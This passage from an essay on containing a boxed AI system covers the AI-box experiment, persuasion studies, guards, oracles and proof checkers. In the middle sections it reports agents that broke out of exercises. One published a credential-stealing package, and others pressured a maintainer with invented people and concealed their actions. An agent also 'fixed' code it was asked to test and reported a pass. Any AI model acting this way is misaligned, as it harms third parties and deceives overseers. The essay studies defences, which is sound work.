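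The best-known evidence about people comes from a role-playing game. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, devised it in 2002 for people who said they could simply refuse to release a boxed AI. He played the AI in a private text chat that lasted at least two hours, and another person played the gatekeeper. Yudkowsky would pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second if the gatekeeper had not agreed to release him by the end.

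He won both games. In *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he writes that people later offered him stakes of thousands of dollars, and that he played three more games, winning one and losing two. Bloom and Multicore write in *AI Boxing (Containment)* that another player, Justin Corwin, played 26 games and also persuaded many, but not all, of his gatekeepers.

After the second game, Yudkowsky wrote rules for future ones:

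- The AI player may use any argument, but may not offer real money or make real threats.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up, but may refuse for any reason or none.
- If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed.
- The AI player decides the result of any test the gatekeeper pretends to run.
- The gatekeeper decides alone, without asking friends or a committee.
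- Neither player may reveal what they said unless both agree.

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". His policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they could not imagine an AI persuading them. Even if his five gatekeepers had been a random sample, three wins out of five would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. Other players' reports are just as hard to combine. Tuxedage claims in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* that winning is much easier than most people assume, but the AI player in *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating* lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting.

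The secrecy rule prevents outsiders from judging whether the winning arguments would work on anyone else. Yudkowsky justified the rule by saying that people who read the arguments would say they would have resisted them. After pinkgothic (2015) published an account of a game in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, one reader did reply that they would never have done what the gatekeeper did.

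The rules also exclude most of the defences a laboratory would have. One commenter on the lost game said they would respond to a real AI by thinking about its proposal overnight and asking other people. A company could also test the proposal, and the AI would not get to choose the result.

The biggest problem with applying Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment to the company with the boxed system is how the experiment defines a win. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper releases the AI, so getting the gatekeeper to accept a blueprint for a dangerous machine doesn't count. The company's engineers accept blueprints every day and may never be asked to release the system. Yudkowsky also suggested a variant closer to the company's situation, in which a judge decides whether the gatekeeper has accepted a harmful gift.

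The games show that some people who feel certain they could refuse are wrong. A capable AI system might also argue better than the human players did. But every game was a conversation, which a one-way link does not allow.

### A fixed message and a conversation

Studies that compare a fixed message with a conversation give a rough idea of how much persuasive power a one-way link removes. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) makes the largest such comparison. Across three experiments, 76,977 British adults rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with political statements, before and after an AI model tried to change their minds. Most held a conversation with the model, but some only read a 200-word message it wrote.

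A conversation moved opinions more than a message alone did, by 2.94 points for GPT-4o and 3.60 points for GPT-4.5. These differences are 41 and 52 per cent of the message's effect, so the message alone moved opinions by about seven points, roughly 70 per cent as much as a conversation.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared text conversations with an AI to campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds with a human speaker. The conversations changed more minds on both issues tested, although the video result for one issue came from an earlier study and needed statistical adjustment. The comparison does not isolate the effect of conversation, because the two formats also differed in medium and in whether the speaker was human.

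Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, gave 200 Hebrew speakers either a conversation or written paragraphs, from either a person or an AI, and found almost no difference in how many of their answers to five policy questions changed. With only 50 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference as large as the one in the British experiments.

| Study | Measure | Fixed version | Conversation | Fixed version's share of the effect |
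|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o | Points on a 100-point scale | About 7.2 | About 10.1 | 71% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4.5 | Points on a 100-point scale | About 6.9 | About 10.5 | 66% |
| Chen and colleagues, immigration | Rise in percentage who agree | 13.5 | 20.3 | 67% |
| Chen and colleagues, minimum wage | Rise in percentage who agree | 5.9 | 13.6 | 43% |
| Havin and Kleinman | Percentage of answers changed | 18.4 | 19.2 | 96% |

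The British figures may overstate the value of conversation itself, because an average conversation lasted nine minutes and could include many more arguments than a 200-word message. A boxed system that can send a long report could make up part of the difference. *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (Alavi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this imbalance by putting the same facts and arguments about sustainability into an essay, a chatbot and a text game. Participants still rated the chatbot highest, and it made the topic seem more important to them, but how persuasive a format felt did not match how much people remembered.

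A system behind a diode also cannot learn about its readers, but this may reduce its persuasiveness only slightly. In the British experiments, giving a model information about the person it was talking to increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalising the arguments added more than one point. The number of factual claims mattered much more, with each extra claim associated with a further 0.3 points.

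### Limiting how much the system writes

Because quantity matters, a guard may be able to defend against persuasion by limiting it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI models still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters.

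The debaters then spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place, which narrowed the gap slightly. The AI had been writing almost 300 words per reply with no delay. When the researchers limited it to about 50 words per reply and a human writing speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims it made in each conversation fell from about 37 to 12.

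A word limit would be easy to add to the boxed system's guard, and the chemists might need only a structure, a dose and two sentences of explanation. But participants who talked to the limited AI rated how much they had learned almost 12 points lower on a 100-point scale. The limit would also still leave the AI about as persuasive as a champion debater. The experiment changed speed and length together, so a word limit alone could have a smaller effect, especially on a report that people read at their own pace.

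A reader's impression of honesty is a poor substitute for checking claims. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned something from false claims as often as from true ones. *Import AI 414*, a newsletter by Clark (2025), describes a different experiment in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than people at steering others towards answers, right or wrong.

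### From changed opinions to actions

The company needs to know what its staff will do, and opinions are a poor guide to that. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 14,779 British adults and had AI models try to persuade people to sign real petitions. Signing required a name and an email address on a separate website. People who talked to a persuasive AI were more likely to sign than those who chatted about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

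Packing a conversation with facts changed opinions more than any other method but produced the fewest signatures. A word limit might therefore do less to prevent a reckless action than the debating experiment suggests. The increase in signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Engineers who want a design to work are in a similar position, since the system would only have to get them to act a little sooner or check a little less.

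The result was similar for charitable donations in the study with the debaters. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus, and those who had talked to an AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional fundraisers.

The participants in these studies were members of the public paid to take part, and signing a petition or giving away a few pence is a minor decision. None of the studies tested trained staff making a decision that could kill someone. An engineer who installs a pump controller is responsible for what happens to patients, has relevant training and can ask colleagues. Knowledge seems to offer some protection, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

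The engineers would also know that the system might be trying to manipulate them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, come closest to testing the effect of this knowledge. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy, and varied only what people learned about the chatbot beforehand.

| What participants saw | Average change of opinion, out of 100 |
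|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A label identifying the chatbot as AI | 13.1 points |
| The label and the chatbot's instructions, including its aim to persuade | 6.3 points |

The label made no difference, probably because almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Learning which position the chatbot would argue for, and that it had instructions to hide its purpose, only halved its effect. The company can warn its staff only in general terms, because it does not know whether the boxed system is trying to persuade them of anything in particular. A general warning may work less well than a specific one, and people may get used to it.

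### Reviewers who approve every item

Most harmful designs could pass review without anyone being persuaded, because a reviewer only has to miss the fault. Reviewing thousands of ordinary designs makes this more likely. If one engineer reviews all 1,000 of the boxed system's answers in an eight-hour day, each answer gets 29 seconds. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, the engineer sees a harmful one about every ten days, and may come to expect the next one to be fine. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. People are also generally worse at spotting things they rarely see.

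A second reviewer catches more harmful answers when working independently of the first. Suppose there are 100 harmful answers and each reviewer misses 20 per cent of those they check. One reviewer lets 20 through, and a second who checks everything afresh reduces this to four. But if the second reviewer accepts half of the first's approvals without checking them, 12 get through. The company should therefore keep the first reviewer's decisions from the second until both have finished.

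The company can also measure its error rate by slipping designs with known faults into the queue. The test measures how often reviewers catch faults that the company's engineers can think of, but not how often they would catch one that nobody there has imagined. It also keeps the reviewers alert, because they know some of the designs are bad.

A reviewer who notices something must also be willing to act on it. OpenAI's on-call staff saw the warnings in June 2026 and advised that the test could continue.

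### A package that ran on 15 computers

A program acts as soon as a computer runs it, and some computers run programs automatically. One incident that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 shows how little a person may have to do. Claude Mythos 5 was attacking a fictional company as an exercise, on machines that Anthropic wrongly believed had no internet connection. It found setup instructions for the company's new developers, which included installing a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. No package with that name existed. Claude wrote a malicious one and published it under that name, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it.

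The registry was real, and the package stayed online for about an hour. In that time, 15 real computers downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malicious code. Anthropic believes the scanner treated anything from the registry as safe to install. The hidden code sent the company's credentials to a collection point that Claude had set up, and Claude used them to reach more of the company's systems.

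Claude had not chosen this company and did not know it existed. When automated scanners began installing the package, Claude thought they were scripted characters in the exercise. PyPI's security systems then removed the package.

Claude needed a two-way connection to do this. It had to open an email account and a registry account before it could publish anything, and several of its attempts failed. It also needed the connection to collect and use the credentials. A diode would have prevented all of these steps.

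Once the package was public, however, the 15 computers ran it without further help from Claude. The same could happen if an employee took a program from a boxed system and published it. The program could then delete files on any computer that ran it or send that computer's data to a stranger.

The scanner's owner had built it to handle malicious code, but it still had access to credentials worth stealing. The company with the boxed system should keep other systems' passwords off both its guard and its test machines.

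### The UK institute's tests

In the same month, AI agents targeted people directly during tests at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, the institute ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the real internet that went beyond the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

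In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. One recipient grew suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment.

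AISI noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. It found no evidence of real harm, but said that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance rather than on a technical barrier.

In these tests, the scanner in Anthropic's case ran the malicious package automatically, while people stopped the most serious attempts. Their success is some evidence against the fifth premise, but very few people were involved, and they had an advantage because maintainers of public projects regularly receive code from strangers and have reason to distrust it. The boxed system's engineers receive code from a product their company bought because it is useful, and most of that code works.

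The agent could also see people's objections and change its approach, which a system behind a diode could not do. It could try more than once, but each attempt gave people another chance to become suspicious.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the models' behaviour in the tests. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell emphasises the role of the people who gave the agents a hacking task and the means to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thinks that similar behaviour from several developers' models suggests a problem that is hard to remove. AISI says that some instructions wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, but that agents also went out of bounds when the task did have one. Both views support the same precaution for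 the company, since its engineers cannot tell from a finished file why the system wrote it that way.

The agents' attempts to reach AI coding tools show that the receiver may also be another AI. A written report is harmless to most computers, but an AI assistant may treat a sentence in it as an instruction, as Copilot did in the EchoLeak case. If the engineers use an assistant to summarise the boxed system's reports, that assistant should have no access to their email, their files or the internet.

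### Precautions on the receiving side

The company can take several precautions after an item has passed the guard. They work even if the guard has failed, provided the item has not also taken over the machines the company uses to check it.

**Test rigs.** Engineers can test a pump controller on a rig, with a pump that fills a jug of water and a computer that has no network connection. They wipe the computer afterwards. The suspicious recipient tested the agent's code this way. A rig catches faults that appear under the conditions the engineers try, such as a low battery. It will probably miss a fault that appears only after 400 days of use, unless they can speed up the controller's clock. The engineers must also keep the results out of the questions they send back to the box.

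**Independent rebuilding.** The engineers can write their own program from the system's description of the method instead of installing the one it produced. This leaves behind anything hidden in the file, much as retyping messages between classified networks did. It also forces someone to understand the design. But the engineers will copy any fault in the method, just as chemists who make a compound from its structure will reproduce any toxic effect it has. Rebuilding also uses up much of the time the system was meant to save.

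Waiting a day before installing new packages from PyPI would have been enough to avoid Claude's package, which was gone after an hour. The delay would have worked because other people were checking the registry in the meantime. Nobody outside the company is checking its pump controllers, so a delay there helps only if the company's own staff use the time to run tests.

Delay may also weaken persuasion. In the 2025 British experiments, only 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month. In the study with the debaters, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. An engineer who must wait a month before acting on a report may be less enthusiastic by then, unless they reread it on the day of the decision. Such a long delay is impractical when the need is urgent, such as when a hospital needs a pump the next day.

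The agent in AISI's tests pressured the maintainer because the maintainer could approve the code. The company can give the job of reading the system's arguments and the power to approve its designs to different people. One group reads the system's reports and proposes tests, but cannot install or make anything. Another group decides what to use and sees only the design and the test results. To get a bad design approved by argument alone, the system would have to persuade readers who then persuade their colleagues, and the colleagues could check what they hear against the test results.

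When one group reads the AI's report and a second judges the design from test results without seeing the report, the protection depends on the quality of those results. If the readers choose all the tests, a persuasive report could lead them to leave out the one that matters, so the second group should choose some of its own. That group will sometimes reject a good design because it has not seen the explanation.

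## Restricting output to answers that can be checked

The company can also avoid much of the danger by changing what it asks the system. If a guard can check an answer completely, it can pass every useful answer and block every harmful one, so the third premise fails. If every permitted answer leads to an action the company would accept, the fifth premise matters little, because nobody can use the output harmfully. However, both approaches rule out many of the questions that make the system worth having.

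The permitted output can be a single yes or no, a choice from a list, a number within a range, a formal proof, a program with a proof about its behaviour, or free text. Each of these gives the system more choice over what it outputs than the one before.

### Yes, no and short lists

A one-bit answer is too short to carry a design or an argument, but it can still do harm if it is wrong. If the chemists ask whether a compound is safe for patients and trust a false yes, the answer could kill someone. The company should therefore ask only questions where acting on either answer would be acceptable, such as Yampolskiy's question about which cure to test first.

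The system can also be limited to choosing from a list of options that people have vetted. Suppose it chooses one of 50 compounds for the next trial, and chemists have already established that all 50 are safe enough to try. The guard only has to check that the answer is on the list, and the worst choice wastes a trial.

A system that must choose a dose in whole milligrams from 10 to 50 has 41 choices. The chemists may not need to test every dose if the harm rises steadily with the amount. But if the system sets the doses of two drugs that patients take together, there are 1,681 combinations, and some may be dangerous even though each dose is safe alone.

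### The low-bandwidth oracle

In AI research, an "oracle" is a system that can only answer questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) presents two oracle designs based on pessimistic assumptions: the system may be arbitrarily intelligent, it values escape above everything else, and at least one possible answer would lead people to release it.

Their low-bandwidth oracle makes that answer unavailable:

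1. The operators write a list of permitted answers, none of which could lead to the system's release.
2. The system picks one.
3. The operators act on it and see what happens.
4. The system receives a reward that depends on the result, and the episode ends.

With 50 compounds, the reward could be (50 − r)/49, where r is the chosen compound's rank in the trials, so the system would get 1 for choosing the best compound and 0 for the worst. Ranking the compounds would require testing all of them, so the company might prefer a method that Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest for research projects. The company would test the system's choice and another compound picked at random, then reward the system according to how much better its choice did.

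The design assumes that the system cares only about the reward for its current answer. A system that planned further ahead, or several systems working together, could spread a dangerous message over several harmless answers. Suppose the operators trust any message of up to five bits but want an answer with 1,024 possible values, which takes ten bits. They can safely get half from each of two systems only if they can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

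If the operators cannot list the answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and permitting only shorter ones. They do not explain how to estimate it. Babcock and colleagues left for future research a similar limit that would exclude messages complex enough to manipulate people.

Their model also counts only escape as a failure. An answer that poisoned a patient while the system stayed in its box would count as safe, so the company needs a stricter list than the model requires. The operators' reaction to an answer can distort the reward. If they assign their best staff to the chosen compound, it may succeed for that reason. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions where hearing the answer does not change which answer is best.

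### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design allows longer answers by removing the system's reason to influence its readers. Suppose the company asks what percentage of patients in a planned trial will develop a rash.

1. The system makes a prediction, and a computer stores it unread.
2. The computer makes a random draw. In a small share of cases, perhaps one in 100, it hides the prediction from people permanently. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
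3. After an erasure, the trial goes ahead. An automatic grader compares the hidden prediction with the result and rewards the system for accuracy.
4. In all other cases, the operators shut the system down with no reward, and only then read the prediction.

Let F be the trial's result and o the prediction, and let I equal 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where S is a scoring rule that gives the best average score to an honest estimate, such as −(F − o)². The system does best by predicting the average result it expects after an erasure. Nobody reads the prediction in that case, so the prediction cannot affect the result. When people do read it, the reward is already fixed at zero. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) puts the principle in general terms: whenever the system has an incentive to influence the world,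 it lacks the ability.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the predicted figure. A company on course to earn 6 would therefore earn 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. A published prediction of 10.5 would come true, so a system rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions could learn to inflate them. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6. Its error on erased predictions fell to zero, but its published predictions stayed inaccurate because they described what would happen if nobody read them. Such predictions can still be useful, for example to an engineer who wants to know whether a pump will fail if nobody intervenes.

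The method has practical drawbacks. After an erasure, the company must run the trial even if the hidden answer would have persuaded it not to. It also must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first could then predict that people will read the second one's answer.

Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, points out in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that the counterfactual oracle design amounts to training a system on a random sample of its own questions. Good scores on that sample do not prove that the system's only aim is accuracy in the current episode. According to *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, several kinds of system can fit the same historical data equally well, including some that predict the actual world and some that predict a counterfactual one.

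The grader is another weak point, since it is a physical machine that a capable system might tamper with. Dai thinks a simple comparison with an independently recorded result makes tampering less likely, but worries that a hostile party could take control of the grading later. Other groups' oracles are also a problem if their draws are separate, because people will still be reading some oracles' predictions when another's are erased, and the oracles may learn manipulative predictions from one another.

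*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model the system uses for planning. The operators lose no real answers, but they must be able to build that model into the system.

Neither of Armstrong and O'Rourke's designs fits a strict diode, because a reward that depends on the outcome is a return path. The company could train the system first and then run a fixed copy behind the diode without rewards. The company would then rely on the copy to keep behaving as it did in training.

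### Proof checkers as guards

A proof checker protects against false results whatever the AI system's motives. In Lean, a programming language that can also express mathematical proofs, someone writes the theorem as a formal statement, and a person or an AI system supplies the steps of the proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from fixed rules. This check is mechanical, even though finding the proof may take exceptional ability. The undecidability results discussed earlier don't prevent it, because the kernel only checks whether a given file is a valid proof and doesn't have to determine whether a statement is true without one.

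In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the primes are distributed. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that people who rushed to check the proof turned to con-leche, a checker Breitner had just created. They did not need to trust the AI or follow its reasoning. A guard could run the same check on a proof from a boxed system.

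Mathematicians have begun to use Lean voluntarily as a guard on their own work. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster published three results with Lean proofs in September but held back another because its Lean check had not finished.

### Whether the statement says what people meant

A proof checker such as Lean cannot tell whether the formal statement matches the question. In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that no algorithm can solve a logic problem called 3-SAT much faster than by trying every combination. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's Lean file proves a slightly slower running time than its paper gives. Either running time refutes the hypothesis, so the difference did not matter here,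 but Lean could not have detected it. Anthropic acknowledges in the notes on its proof that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says". The company kept the formal statement short so that a person could compare it with the paper.

Mismatches may be common. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it. It notes that nobody has yet done this systematically for the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October, about 45 per cent of which came with Lean code. In *The Footprint Moved*, a small website called Artificial Wasteland applied Xena's questions to its own 26 Lean files. Six checkers accepted all 26, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

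In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not match its written proof. They also show that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. A guard can avoid much of this difficulty if people write the formal statement themselves and discard the system's prose, because any valid proof of the right statement is then enough. The difficulty returns if engineers read the system's explanation and assume the checker has approved it too.

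### Bugs in the checkers

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean file that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture, a famous arithmetic problem. The disproof was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel had failed to check part of one kind of definition, and could therefore accept a proof of a false statement. A separately written checker called nanoda also accepted the file, because the version in use was a week old and had a different bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report on 28 July.

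It was the second such repair within a week. *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a release note from Lean's developer, Lean FRO, describes an earlier kernel bug that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Paulson doubts that extra checkers help much, because he knows of no case where one caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. de Moura replies that the false proof needed two distinct bugs, and Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) adds that nanoda did not share the kernel's bug. An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the file. Separate checkers help most against accidental errors. They help less against a boxed system that looks for a flaw in each of them, although each extra checker still makes the system's task harder.

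The longer-term fix is to prove that the checkers are correct. De Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that Claude, under Breitner's close supervision, wrote a checker called con-leche and a proof that it is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's own code, but not in the compiler and runtime that turn the code into a working program. Breitner therefore used AI to produce a second version in another language, Rust, because the same fault is unlikely to exist in both sets of tools.

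The guard should accept proofs only in the plain format that Lean exports for outside checkers, because an ordinary Lean file can run programs while Lean reads it. The guard would still need several up-to-date checkers, because Kumar's file got past the checkers themselves.

Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but a containment system has to account for an agent that tries without being asked.

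### Valid proofs with chosen details

A theorem usually has many valid proofs, and the system could hide a message in its choice of which one to send. A readable file could also contain an argument aimed at the mathematicians. The company can remove names and comments, but the system could still hide a message in its choice of steps. If the company only needs to know whether the theorem is true, the guard can report that the proof passed and then delete it. Mathematicians would then lose the explanation of why the theorem is true, which is often what they most want.

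In *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to recover a whole proof without letting the system choose it. The guard would tell people only whether it had accepted a proof, always after exactly ten minutes so that the timing revealed nothing. People would ask one copy of the system for a proof of length one, a fresh copy for a proof of length two, and so on until one succeeded. They would then ask whether a proof of that length begins with 0 or 1, and determine each later digit in the same way. If every copy did its best, the result would be the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs.

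The guard checks each proof, so a copy of the AI cannot fake success, but it can pretend to fail. Christiano expected a severe penalty to prevent this. Readers objected that copies might accept the penalty to help a later copy get a harmful message out, and he added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

Even a proof with no hidden message can do damage. Suppose the system finds a fast way to factor large numbers and proves that it works. Publishing the method would endanger any encryption that depends on factoring being hard, and merely announcing that it exists would encourage others to look for it. A checker can't assess these consequences, so people have to decide beforehand which questions to ask and who may see the answers.

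### Programs that carry their own proofs

George Necula and Peter Lee extended proof checking to untrusted software in the 1990s with *proof-carrying code*. The receiver publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a program may read only certain parts of memory. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The receiver's computer works out from the program what the proof must establish, and runs the program only if the proof establishes it. If someone alters the program in transit, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy.

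Tying the proof to the exact program matters when AI systems are involved. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* describes how an early version of Gemini, asked to test a deliberately faulty sorting program, corrected the program and then reported that it had passed.

The company could use this method to enforce the flow limit on its pumps. It could add rules that require an alarm when the battery runs low and forbid the program from contacting other machines. The system could still choose anything the rules left open. Engineers would have to think of each rule, but they could reuse the rules for every later controller.

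As with seL4, a proof covers only part of what runs. In April 2026, a report on kirancodes.me described two bugs in and around lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that unpacking a compressed file restores the original. One was in a part of the program that nobody had written a specification for. The other was in the Lean runtime, which the proof assumes is correct. The proved code had no known bugs.

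It can be hard to agree on which code has been verified. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) followed up on five vulnerabilities in CE Labs' cryptographic libraries that Symbolic's researchers had already published. Afterward, the two firms still disagreed about whether any of the five were in verified code. A buyer who reads only the word "verified" would not know which parts it applies to.

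### Gatekeepers and models of the world

David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending this approach to physical actions in their 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Their framework combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI's output meets the specification in that model. Safeguarded AI, a British research programme that Dalrymple led, used the term "gatekeeper" for a system that lets an AI act only within such limits.

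For the pump, the model would describe the motor, the battery and how fast a patient's body clears the drug. The guarantee might be that the chance of a dangerous drug level in the blood is below one in a million. That figure would hold only in the model. If the model left out patients with kidney failure, who may clear the drug more slowly, the controller could kill one of them even if the proof contained no errors.

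Adding detail to the formal model makes it more realistic but longer, so people have more to review. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* gives the example of a nuclear reactor, where a proof about the controller may need assumptions about the compiler, the chip and how temperatures change. Even chips can behave in ways their designers' models leave out.

### Medicine, policy and strategy

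Engineers can model a pump fairly well because people designed it, but no existing model can predict every effect of a new compound on the human body. A poison may therefore satisfy every rule chemists can write.

In policy, people also disagree about what to specify. If the company asked for a plan to share 100 pumps among several hospitals, a checker could confirm that every hospital received at least five, but not that the plan was fair. In strategy, other people respond to the plan, so a proof would also need a model of their choices. Fox distinguishes deciding what people want from stating it precisely enough for a machine, and neither problem has been solved for policy or strategy.

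Some of these questions can still use the narrower kinds of output, as long as the company gives up free text.

| Output | What the system can choose | Use to the company | Main remaining danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | One of two answers | Settles a single question | People act on a wrong answer |
| Item from a list | One of 50 tested compounds | Saves trials | The list contains something unsafe |
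| Number in a range | One of 41 doses | Adjusts a known treatment | Safe numbers combine badly |
| Formal proof | Any valid proof | Reliable new mathematics | Wrong statement, checker bug, hidden message or dangerous truth |
| Program with a proof | Any program that obeys the rules | Software with known limits | Harm that the rules do not mention |
| Free text | Almost anything | Advice, explanations and plans | Persuasion, bad advice and hidden messages |

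The length of an answer is a poor guide to how well a guard can check it. A checker can fully verify a long proof, but it cannot verify that a compound is safe, even though the compound's structure may take only a few hundred bits to describe.
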